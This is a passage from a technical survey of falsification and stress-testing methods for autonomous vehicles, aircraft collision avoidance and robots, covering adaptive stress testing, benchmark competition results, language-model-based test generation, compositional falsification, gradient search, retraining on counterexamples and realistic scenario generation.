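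*Reinforcement learning* learns a policy, a rule that maps the current state to the next input. CRLFal uses one neural network for the policy and a second to estimate how much reward an input will eventually bring. It trains both during the search on up to 10,000 stored steps, and it computes rewards from the causation distance. With a limit of only 100 simulations per trial, it found an input that violated AT1 in every trial, after 30.7 simulations on average. Corso and colleagues warn that such training can be brittle and may need many simulations. Most reinforcement learning methods also need to observe the system after every step.

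### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification tools usually search for the worst violation, which may be a scenario that rarely occurs. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment and cause a collision that no driving system could avoid. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that searches for the most likely failure instead.

They treat the search as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential decisions in which each action leads to a new state and a reward. The roles are the reverse of the usual ones. The system under test is part of the environment, and the learner chooses the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. At each step it picks a disturbance x in state s, the system responds, and the learner receives a reward:

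| Situation | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The run ends in a failure | R, a constant of zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the distance by which it missed one |
| Any earlier step | log p(x given s) |

Over a complete run, the step rewards add up to

log p(x₀ given s₀) + log p(x₁ given s₁) + … = log [p(x₀ given s₀) · p(x₁ given s₁) · …]

The right-hand side is the log probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, or its log probability density if the disturbances vary continuously. Among runs that end in failure, the most likely one therefore has the highest total reward.

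If R is zero, a failure's score is its log-probability, so the learner prefers a failure with a log-probability of −38 to one with −40. A run with a log-probability of −10 in which two aircraft pass 900 feet apart scores −910. If they pass 110 feet apart, the run scores −120, which is higher than the score of a failure with a log-probability of −150. R must therefore be large enough that every failure scores higher than any run without one. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) get the same result with a large fixed penalty for any run that ends without a failure. In their example of a car approaching a crosswalk, they add the final distance between car and pedestrian to this penalty, so that the learner finds out early in the search how to bring the two together.

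Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software in compiled form, so the testers ran Monte Carlo tree search over the simulator's random seeds. At each step, the search passes a seed to the simulator, which uses it to generate a random disturbance and returns the disturbance's likelihood, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. To return to an earlier point in the tree, the search restarts the simulation and replays the seeds that led there.

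Neighboring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot improve a seed by adjusting it slightly. It can only try more seeds or go back to good ones. After N visits to a point, Lee and colleagues allow about 0.5 × N^0.85 different seeds there, which is 25 after 100 visits. Once a point has reached its limit, the search picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c√(log N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after that seed, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the weight of exploration.

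The failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The testers drew 100 starting situations from a statistical model of US air traffic, favoring those likely to end in a near collision, and simulated 2,000 encounters from each. They found near collisions in 18 of the 100. Both the starting situations and the search favored near collisions, so this figure is not a failure rate in service. In each of the other 82 situations, either no near collision was possible or the search missed it.

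In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond to the first warning, so the aircraft told to climb was already below the other one. In other cases, an aircraft turned unusually fast, or a pilot maneuvered against the instruction before obeying it.

The usefulness of such results depends on the model of disturbances. Lee and colleagues judged one encounter, which combined a fast turn with a steep descent, very unlikely in real operations, even though its probability density under the model was 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, about twelve times that of an altitude crossing they also show. Experts therefore still have to review the failures that the search rates as likely. Koren and colleagues add that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can settle on a failure that is the most likely only among similar ones.

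Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS, the system it was to replace. The learner received a reward when ACAS X failed and a penalty when TCAS failed. In ordinary simulations, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. The parallel search looked for the exceptions, where ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't. The testers reported their findings to the development team, and a US aviation standards body accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

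### The 2026 competition

Two recent tools use a *language model* to propose inputs. The model's prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the results of earlier tests. The model replies with new control points. GLLMPro, which entered the competition in 2026, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 and requests up to eight inputs at a time. Ordinary software discards malformed and repeated proposals before the simulator runs the rest.

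Eight tools took part in 2026, with ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The table gives fixed-format results for five requirements. Each entry shows the number of successful trials, with the average number of simulations in those trials in brackets. Under AT6b, if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds. CC5 concerns the gaps between the five cars. A dash means the team reported no result.

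| Tool | AT1 | AT51 | AT53 | AT6b | CC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 0 | 10 (20.5) | 10 (1.5) | 10 (472.2) | 10 (37.4) |
| ATheNA (annealing) | 0 | 10 (85.9) | 10 (13.1) | 9 (293.6) | 10 (91.9) |
| ForeSee (CMA-ES) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (34.0) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (252.4) | 10 (52.2) |
| ConBO-LS (Bayesian) | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (10.1) | 10 (4.1) | 6 (782.2) | 10 (32.2) |
| ARIsTEO (surrogate) | 0 | 10 (13.5) | 10 (1.7) | 4 (981.8) | 10 (33.4) |
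| FlexiFal (surrogate) | – | 10 (77.5) | 10 (75.0) | 10 (265.0) | 10 (450.0) |
| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 10 (30.7) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (13) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (4.5) |
| GLLMPro (language model) | 10 (1) | 10 (36.4) | 10 (1.7) | 9 (316.7) | 7 (250.9) |

GLLMPro violated AT1 on its first simulation in every trial but did worse than random sampling on CC5. CRLFal succeeded in every trial on all five requirements. AT53 is a weak test of the tools because even random sampling violates it almost at once.

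Khandait and colleagues declare no winner and advise engineers to choose according to their needs. The results support that caution. The averages leave out unsuccessful trials, which makes tools that succeed only on lucky runs look better than they are. On CCx, another requirement for the five cars, ATheNA averaged 46.7 simulations and random sampling 396.7, but ATheNA succeeded in only three trials and random sampling in six. If each unsuccessful trial counts as 1,500 simulations, random sampling does better, with an average of 838 compared with 1,064 for ATheNA.

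The difference between ForeSee's eight successes in ten trials on AT1 and CRLFal's ten could also be due to chance, since a tool that succeeds 80% of the time has an 11% chance of succeeding in all ten trials.

Teams prepared to very different degrees. Under the rules, configurations should not use extra knowledge of the solutions, yet ATheNA's developers reverse-engineered every model to write their scores. FlexiFal's developers used trial and error to look for the smallest training set that still led to a violation. A team's results do not include the simulations it runs for such adjustments. ConBO-LS, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because it split a total of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model.

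Participation was also uneven. The results for ConBO-LS date from 2025, and FReaK did not enter in 2026. FReaK fits a linear surrogate and calculates the worst trajectory in it directly. In the free format of 2025, it was the best competition tool on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues later used. One of these requires the pressure in a steam condenser to stay between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds. FReaK found a violation in all ten trials, after 45.1 simulations on average. No tool that attempted this requirement in 2026 found a violation.

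### LLM-Falsifier and its prompt

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented LLM-Falsifier, which asks a language model for one input at a time. Its prompt includes the critical time and the ten most recent tests in order. The researchers compared it with the tools of the 2025 competition in the free format, ranking them all by number of successful trials and then by average number of simulations. They stopped each trial after 100 simulations to limit costs.

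LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, it found a violation in the first simulation of every trial. A language model can draw inferences from the signal names before any simulation has run, when a numerical optimizer has no results to guide its search.

LLM-Falsifier failed where such inferences don't help. In 100 simulations, it never violated the steam condenser's requirement or AT51 and AT54, whose scores take only a few fixed values. In another model, a neural network moves a levitating magnet to a given position. LLM-Falsifier violated the basic requirement for this controller in one of ten trials and never violated a harder version. Random sampling violated the basic requirement in every trial, after 38.6 simulations on average. At that rate, a random search limited to 100 simulations would succeed about nine times in ten.

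GLLMPro found a violation of AT51 in all ten trials, but it used the fixed format, in which random sampling also finds one quickly. The format may therefore explain the difference between the two language-model tools' results.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, four increasingly detailed prompts to find out which information helped. The table again shows successful trials and the average number of simulations.

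| Information in the prompt | AT1 | AT6b | CC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input ranges and past scores | 9 (25.2) | 5 (60.2) | 10 (12.0) |
| Also the requirement and signal names | 10 (1.4) | 9 (50.7) | 5 (59.0) |
| Also output values during each run | 10 (1.4) | 10 (14.2) | 4 (49.5) |
| Also the critical time | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.3) | 7 (29.0) |

On AT1, the names and the requirement accounted for nearly all the difference. On AT6b, where the car must go fast while its engine turns slowly, the output values helped most. On CC5, the model did best when given only numbers, so extra information can also mislead it.

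Given the bare prompt, the model found a violation of NNx, another requirement for the magnet controller, on its first simulation in all ten trials. Random sampling in the free format found none. The prompt included neither the requirement nor any names, so the model cannot have worked out the input by reasoning. A plausible explanation is that language models tend to propose round or extreme numbers, which random sampling almost never draws. The full-throttle input that violates AT1 is also extreme. A simple program that tried constant extreme inputs first would find it within a few simulations, but the comparison includes no such program.

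The language models may also have seen these problems in training. The car model dates from 2015, and the organizers keep the benchmark models and results in a public repository. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, even print the aim of ATheNA's manual score for AT1, which nearly reveals the solution. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and their prompt experiment cannot rule it out, because the signal names that support reasoning could also trigger recall. They did inspect the written reasoning of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, which derived the AT1 input from the meaning of the requirement. This makes reasoning plausible for AT1 but does not exclude recall, and they did not have access to the GPT-5 models' reasoning. A test on unpublished systems, or on the same systems with altered dynamics and limits, would be more informative.

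The ranking also depends on which tools are compared. On CC5, LLM-Falsifier came first with 17.1 simulations, while random sampling needed 28.5 and the best tool of 2025 needed 31.4. CRLFal, new in 2026, needed 4.5, although it used the fixed format.

Simulation counts leave out the time a tool spends choosing what to simulate. With the strongest model, LLM-Falsifier took 81.8 seconds per iteration on the car, so its average of 4.7 simulations for AT6b would take about six and a half minutes. Random sampling needed 251.3 simulations in the free format, so it would finish sooner if each simulation took less than about 1.5 seconds. If each simulation took an hour, LLM-Falsifier would take about five hours and random sampling more than ten days. But random tests are independent, so a tester with 50 machines could run them in parallel and also finish in about five hours.

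## Tracing neural-network errors to failures of the whole system

The search methods described so far vary a short list of numbers. Each image from the braking car's camera consists of 1.8 million numbers, and almost all combinations of values are noise that no camera would record. A tester can instead start from a real photograph and adjust pixels until the network's output is wrong. But weather and traffic don't alter images pixel by pixel, so an error found this way is weak evidence about failures in ordinary use.

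Even a realistic misreading by the network may be harmless. In *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, Yang and Ozay (2021) point out that a changed output from a learned component need not lead to bad behavior, since a car can often avoid an obstacle by turning either left or right. Testers therefore need to find situations where a wrong answer from the network would make the whole system fail.

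### Compositional falsification

The method that Dreossi and colleagues published in 2017, *compositional falsification*, does this. It analyzes the network and the rest of the system separately, then combines the results. In their braking car, the network is a classifier that decides whether there is a car ahead. The method has five steps:

1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one. The simulator knows where the obstacle is, so this version needs no images, and a scenario consists of only two numbers, the car's initial speed and its distance from the obstacle. Simulate many combinations and call the set that satisfies the requirement U⁺.
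2. Replace the classifier with one that is always wrong, repeat the simulations and call the set that satisfies the requirement U⁻.
3. Remove U⁻ from U⁺. What remains is the *region of uncertainty*, where the system passes with a perfect classifier and fails with an always-wrong one.
4. Search for images that belong to this region and that the real classifier misreads.
5. Run the complete system, with the real classifier, on the scenarios behind those images.

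| Perfect classifier | Always-wrong classifier | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | Pass | Classifier errors probably don't matter here |
| Fail | Fail | A better classifier would not help, for example because the car is too close to stop |
| Pass | Fail | Region of uncertainty: search the images |

For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues replaced 1.8 million pixel values with three meaningful parameters. In a picture of a desert road, they varied the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose 1,000 evenly spread combinations of these values, generated the pictures, ran the classifier on each and interpolated between the results. With little computation, this produced a map of where the classifier misses the car.

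On 300 random test pictures, a map of the image classifier AlexNet differed from the classifier's output 8.7% of the time. For Inception-v3, another image classifier, the figure was 17.3%. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road and recognized them better in either lane.

### The braking example

In the main case study, the car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary car, travelling at up to 40 mph, and must not hit it. Radar measures the distance within 30 metres, so the controller relies on the classifier only for obstacles farther away. The search for harmful classifier errors can therefore ignore closer obstacles.

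Dreossi and colleagues looked in this region for pictures that AlexNet misreads, such as a dark picture with the car near the center of the road. They then ran the complete system:

| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Classifier | Robustness | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 40 | Misreads the picture | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 | 45 | Misreads the picture | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 | 56 | Misreads the picture | −24.38 | Collision |
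| 28 | 50 | Misreads the picture | +9.93 | No collision |
| 25 | 45 | Misreads the picture | +7.67 | No collision |
| 27 | 45 | Correct after the other car moves sideways | +9.09 | No collision |
| 31 | 56 | Correct after the other car moves sideways | +12.41 | No collision |

The two runs at 27 mph and 45 metres are the best evidence that the misreading caused the crash, because they differ only in the sideways position of the other car.

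The run at 28 mph and 50 metres shows why step 5 is necessary. The always-wrong classifier misreads every picture in a run, but a real classifier may miss the car at first and recognize it a moment later. That would explain why some misreadings in the region caused no system failure.

Inception-v3 made an isolated error among many correct answers, on a picture of a car 4.88 metres away. A component test would count this as a failure, but at that distance the controller uses radar and ignores the classifier. Starting from 4.88 metres away, the controlled car crashes at any speed between 4 and 40 mph, as it does with a perfect classifier.

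AlexNet and Inception-v3 are long outdated, so these results illustrate the method and are no guide to the reliability of current networks.

### What the method can miss

The tester chooses the image parameters by hand, and the search can find only failures that those parameters can produce. If the parameters are sideways position, distance and brightness, the search cannot discover that a classifier fails on wet roads. The tester must also specify how the image parameters correspond to the simulation, for example that a distance of 40 metres is 0.2 on the image scale.

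Learned image models are an alternative. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that generates an image from the system's state. The controller must respond to the generated image as it would to the real one, but the two don't have to match pixel by pixel. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds learned variables for differences between images of the same state. In its experiments, uniform sampling of these variables and the starting states found most of the failing trajectories. With such models, testers don't have to name each parameter, but the search is likely to miss conditions that are absent from the training images.

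Some errors cause system failures only when they occur in sequence. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the perception system temporarily stopped detecting the car ahead on a highway. When the car went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the system had detected the car again, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

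An always-wrong classifier is therefore not always the worst case. Suppose a car switches to a backup sensor when its camera has detected nothing for a full second. The car might pass with a perfect camera and with one that never detects anything, but crash if the camera loses the obstacle for half a second at a time. Step 3 would discard this scenario. Dreossi and colleagues also describe a simpler version that skips the always-wrong classifier and keeps every scenario in U⁺, including this one, but step 4 would still examine individual images rather than sequences. Searching all sequences is much harder, since even 30 frames allow 2³⁰, or about a billion, patterns of right and wrong answers.

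The subtraction is also harder when a system has several learned components. Two yes/no classifiers have four combinations of perfect and always-wrong versions, and ten have 1,024. A detector that outputs positions has no single always-wrong version, because it can be wrong by any amount in any direction.

The components also affect one another. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) assumes in some simulations that a car's driving policy fails 100 to 1,000 times as often after a perception failure as after a timely detection. Perception failures were rare, however, so the policy's failure rate after timely detection had the larger effect on safety.

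### Searching with gradients

If a tester can calculate how a small change in an input affects the outcome, the search can move directly toward a failure. Let sₖ be the system's state at step k and uₖ the input. Close to a given run, small changes δ approximately follow

δsₖ₊₁ = Aₖ δsₖ + Bₖ δuₖ

where the matrices A and B describe the complete closed loop, including the network. For example, if raising an input by 1 raises the next state by 0.5, and each later step preserves 90% of the difference, the effect two steps later is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. Working backward from the end of the run gives the effect of every earlier input in a single pass.

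Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, obtain these matrices from Simulink, so they don't need to know the network's weights. Robustness has abrupt changes of slope, so they minimize a smoother quantity instead. They take the critical time t*, the moment that determined the score, and the point z* that the state would have to reach at that moment to violate the requirement. They then reduce

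J = ½ ‖s(t*) − z*‖²

by repeatedly adjusting the whole input signal.

They tested this on a steam condenser with a neural-network controller and the same pressure limits as in the competition, 87 to 87.5. The steam flow could vary only between 3.99 and 4.01. Starting from three constant inputs, gradient steps lowered robustness from around 0.2 to around 0.0003 but never below zero. They then combined the gradient steps with methods that search more widely:

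| Search method | Runs that found a violation | Average simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random sampling with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 62 |

The violations were small, with an average robustness of about −0.002 in a permitted band 0.5 wide, so a slight error in the condenser model could make them disappear. The method requires smooth functions inside the network. It doesn't work for a classifier whose answer jumps from "car" to "no car", because small changes in the input usually leave the answer the same. With a camera, the gradient would also have to pass through the program that draws the images.

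### A 2026 study of two driving models

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) used gradients without rendering images during the search. They studied SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two *end-to-end* driving models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. They ran closed-loop tests in NeuroNCAP, a simulator with photorealistic scenarios in which the car is about to hit a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle.

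They first checked whether each model had detected the vehicle it hit. DiffusionDrive crashed after detecting the other vehicle in 27.8% of runs and without detecting it in 1.2%, so it had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of its crashes. The figure for SparseDrive was 95.8%. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also attributes most collisions to objects the model had detected, but its share is lower, at 71% to 85%.

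Seyam and colleagues conclude that the problem is planning, but their definition of detection is loose. They count a vehicle as detected if the model finds it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, so some of these crashes could still result from intermittent detection. When they raised the threshold from 50% to 70%, DiffusionDrive's share fell to 89.3%. A more direct test would give the planner the true positions of all vehicles and rerun the crashes, as in step 1 of compositional falsification.

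Rendering one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and an attack needs about 60 attempts. The researchers therefore copied each model's path planner and placed a small trained network in front of it. This network converts a map of the scene, with the true positions of vehicles and lanes, into the internal signals that the planner normally receives from perception. The resulting surrogate needs no images and lets gradients pass through.

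The search adjusted the acceleration and steering of one other vehicle to bring it into the planned path. It kept attacks that differed in timing and angle to avoid finding the same crash repeatedly. For each attack, a separate program looked for an escape route that cleared the other vehicle by at least 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay. It found none for 15% of the attacks, and the researchers discarded these as unavoidable.

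They rendered 50 of the remaining scenes for each model and retrained its planner to follow the escape routes, mixing in ordinary driving data. The search took about 30 processor-hours per model, compared with an estimated 4,300 for rendering every attempt. The table shows collision rates on NeuroNCAP, averaged over three training runs for each retrained model.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
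| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Scripted threats | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attacks found against SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Attacks found against DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

Each model improved most when trained on attacks found against it, which suggests that the search found weaknesses specific to that model. Adding the escape routes to the scripted threats lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 34.3% to 30.8%, so the routes may account for 3.5 points of its 15.1-point advantage over scripted training.

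The surrogate was only moderately accurate. On recorded driving, it missed 43% of the real SparseDrive planner's predicted collisions and 46% of DiffusionDrive's. Of the 50 rendered attacks, 32 made the original SparseDrive crash and 26 made the original DiffusionDrive crash. Attacks that caused no crash were still useful for training because they came with safe routes, but a tester could not report them as counterexamples.

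### Retraining and searching again

Training on failures goes back at least to 2018. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues generated road pictures, added those that a network misread to its training set, retrained it and repeated the process. Their program placed the cars in each picture, so it could label the picture correctly and automatically. It also recorded the settings used to generate each misread picture in a table. A tester could use the table to see, for example, that the network misses white cars driving away on forest roads.

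In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues found failures in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, and then retrained its neural network. The network estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a camera image, and a controller steers it along the centerline. In about 4,000 simulations with varied starting positions, weather and times of day, TaxiNet met its requirement in only 55% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

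To find the cause of the failures, Fremont and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with the true position and reran the counterexamples. All of them passed, so the network's errors had caused every failure. The network performed badly in the early morning, at a runway intersection and on clear afternoons. They suspected that the aircraft's own shadow caused the afternoon failures. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the irregular afternoon performance disappeared.

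They then retrained the network on the same number of images as before, drawn from the full range of simulated conditions. The best version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%. Its performance no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds, but it still failed at the runway intersection, which the averages alone would not have shown.

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how far such repairs extend. They tested three models that control robot arms by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. They changed 25 environment parameters, including object positions, lighting and camera angle, to find a diverse set of environments in which a model usually failed but sometimes succeeded. They then retrained each model on its own successful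 attempts in those environments.

For comparison, they also collected failures by random variation and with CMA-ES, which searched only for high failure rates. They kept some environments from each search out of training. The table shows success rates for π₀.₅, one of the three models.

| Test environments | Original model | Retrained on their search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard tasks | 98.4% | 95.6% |
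| From their search | 38.0% | 81.8% |
| From random variation | 77.4% | 88.1% |
| From CMA-ES | 55.0% | 58.0% |

The retrained model did much better on new environments from the same search but still failed 42% of the time on those from CMA-ES. Retraining another model, π₀-FAST, on its successes in the CMA-ES environments lowered its success rate from 27.9% to 24.8% on unseen environments from that search and from 96.8% to 82.6% on the standard tasks.

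Retraining can have such side effects because it changes a network's behavior in many situations at once. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, measured this in car-following controllers. Retraining on failures found by a verification program eventually produced provably safe controllers, but it changed about 97% of their responses. Their own method, which changes the response only in selected situations and proves the result safe, altered about 8%. It also looks for the harmful action several steps before the violation, since a car may already be going too fast to stop when the danger becomes visible. So far they have applied it only to systems with few state variables.

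The tester found the old counterexamples by looking for weaknesses in the old model. Rerunning them after retraining can show whether the repair worked on known failures, but it can't reveal failures that the retraining introduced. Zhao and colleagues found the environments in all three searches by testing the original models, so a search against the retrained models could find lower success rates than those in the table.

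Seyam and colleagues likewise report no new search against their retrained planners. Such a search should need only modest compute, because they left the perception part unchanged. A tester could copy the new planner into the existing surrogate, check that the surrogate still matches it, and repeat the search in about 30 processor-hours per model.

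## Generating realistic scenarios for vehicles and robots

The settings for traffic and pedestrians limit which failures a search can find, as the image parameters did for the braking car. For example, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) included a pedestrian crossing without a crosswalk in a simulated driving test for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system passed 6 of 14 scenarios but failed this one. A test in which every pedestrian used a crosswalk would not have found this failure.

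If the space of possible scenarios has no limits, a search can often cause a crash simply by having another car ram the tested one. *AuthSim* (2025) reports that such ramming accounts for many generated collisions and counts them as invalid because the tested car was driving normally. The tester therefore needs a space that includes plausible dangers but leaves out impossible events and, as far as possible, crashes that no driver could prevent.

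| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What keeps it realistic | What gets lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameterized template | A fixed situation with a few open settings | A value for each setting | The permitted ranges | Situations without a template |
| Scenario language | A program with probabilities and constraints | Positions and behaviors drawn from the program | The author's constraints | Anything the author left out |
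| Replayed or altered recordings | Driving logs or crash records | Recorded traffic, sometimes with a changed path | Real road users made the original movements | Reactions to the tested car |
| Learned traffic model | Recordings, a map and recent movements | New movements for other road users | Similarity to recordings, limits on acceleration | Behavior that is rare in the recordings |
| Language model | Instructions, crash reports or earlier results | A scenario in a fixed format | Automatic checks or human review | Anything the format cannot express |
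| Learned world simulator | Images, planned actions and text | Artificial camera and lidar data | Training on real video | Guaranteed physical consistency |

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a van is parked on a street with a limit of 50 km/h, and a pedestrian steps out from behind it. A template for this situation could have five parameters (the numbers are illustrative):

| Parameter | Range | Probability |
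| --- | --- | --- |
| Car's speed | 30–50 km/h | Uniform |
| Car's distance from the crossing line when the pedestrian comes into view | 5–60 m | Uniform |
| Gap between the van and the car's path | 0.5–1.5 m | Uniform |
| Walking speed | 0.8–2.0 m/s | Bell-shaped, centered on 1.4 |
| Pause in the car's path | 0–3 s | No pause in 90% of cases, otherwise uniform from 1 to 3 s |

Hard constraints rule out impossible combinations. The van must fit inside the parking lane, the pedestrian must start on the sidewalk and out of the car's view, and no two objects may overlap.

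Falsification needs only the range of each value, while a search for the most likely failure also needs the probabilities. This template draws each value independently. If real pedestrians pause more often when a car is close, the template underestimates how often a pause and a close car occur together.

### Scenario languages

Scenic is a programming language for describing such spaces. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over arrangements of objects, along with constraints that every arrangement must satisfy. It can position objects relative to one another, for example a pedestrian behind a van and the van beside the curb. The programmer can leave the street unspecified, so the same program produces tests at many places on a map.

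*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses Scenic to model a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses hesitantly. The program fixes both starting positions and varies three other values. The pedestrian starts 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres and then hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds. The expression "with hesitateTime (1, 3)" makes Scenic draw the hesitation time uniformly from its range.

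A companion toolkit, VerifAI, draws tests from the program at random or with a guided search, runs them in a simulator, and computes their robustness. According to *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021), researchers had used it to test an aircraft taxiing system and a complete autopilot.

A program can describe a dangerous situation that doesn't occur when the program runs. If a pedestrian starts crossing after a fixed delay, for example, a slow car may arrive after the pedestrian has left. Starting the pedestrian when the tested car reaches a certain distance solves this, but a car meant to cut in has to keep adjusting to the tested car. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) steers the other road users during the run and can choose which of them will cut in. It counts a run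 as successful only if the specified beginning, the intended maneuver and the specified ending all occur.

### Recorded traffic and learned traffic models

Recordings contain details that a programmer might not think of. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the simulator reconstructs a crash and replaces one of the vehicles with the tested car. The other vehicle follows its predetermined path whatever the tested car does.

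Replaying recorded traffic becomes unrealistic as soon as the tested car behaves differently from the original driver. Suppose a recorded pedestrian walked on because the driver had braked. If the tested car doesn't brake, the replayed pedestrian still walks in front of it, although the real one might have stepped back. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver, a replayed car behind may hit it.

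Crashes are also rare in ordinary recordings, so *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) turns harmless logs into crashes. The tester chooses the type of collision and the time until it happens. A model predicts where the other vehicle should end up, and the program generates a path to that point. This path is synthetic, but the street and the surrounding traffic still come from the log.

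A learned traffic model can produce movements that respond to the tested car. Many recent ones are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove random noise added to recorded movements. After training, the model can turn pure noise into a new movement that suits the map and the recent paths of nearby vehicles.

CARS, which Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, present, uses such a model to create dangerous encounters:

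1. At every time step, it scores the surrounding vehicles by how well placed they are to cause a conflict with the tested car. It changes attackers only if another vehicle scores highest for several steps in a row, which happens in 12% to 16% of runs.
2. A diffusion model generates the attacker's next two seconds of acceleration and turning.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model by rewarding it for approaching and hitting the tested car.

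The researchers then check how often the attacker exceeds physical limits, such as 7 m/s² of acceleration or 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. This happens in 0.04% of time steps in CARS, compared with 27.4% for a simpler version of the model whose output at each step follows a single bell curve. A plausible reason is that a driver may pass on the left or the right, and a single curve can cover both options only by also covering the movements in between.

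Staying within these limits shows that a vehicle could move this way, not that a driver would. Unlike the reward in adaptive stress testing, the reward in step 3 also has no term for how common a movement is. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes another way to favor probable scenarios, which changes the score c(x) to

c′(x) = c(x) − λ · p(x)

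where λ sets how much the scenario's probability p(x) counts. The survey also describes a penalty for other drivers who break traffic rules. That prevents many absurd attacks, but real drivers do speed and run red lights, and a strong penalty would hide failures that occur only when they do.

Comparing generated crashes with real ones is a more direct check. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares when drivers react and how hard they brake in each. Its generator, CrashSim, came closer to the real distributions overall than competing methods. Individual scenarios can still be implausible even when the distributions match.

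### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can turn a written description into a simulation. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) starts from crash reports, such as one in which a driver fell asleep and drifted across the center line into oncoming traffic. The language model writes the scenario in an extended version of Scenic, and human assessors compare the resulting simulation with the report. For crashes at T-intersections, nearly 90% of their ratings were "match" or "mostly match". The ratings measure agreement with the report, so they don't reflect errors in details that the report leaves out.

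Language models can also invent scenarios. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) divides the surroundings of the tested car into eight regions. A small model, the Student, gives each of the other vehicles a sequence of regions and target speeds. For example, a car might start at the front left at 32 mph and then move to the region directly ahead of the tested car. A validator discards malformed scenarios and limits speeds to between 0 and 60 mph. When the search stops making progress, a stronger model, the Teacher, gives the Student new instructions.

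About 91% of these scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for PAFOT, which searches the same kind of grid with a genetic algorithm. But the format describes only vehicles, so the Student cannot write the scenario with the pedestrian and the van.

### Learned world simulators

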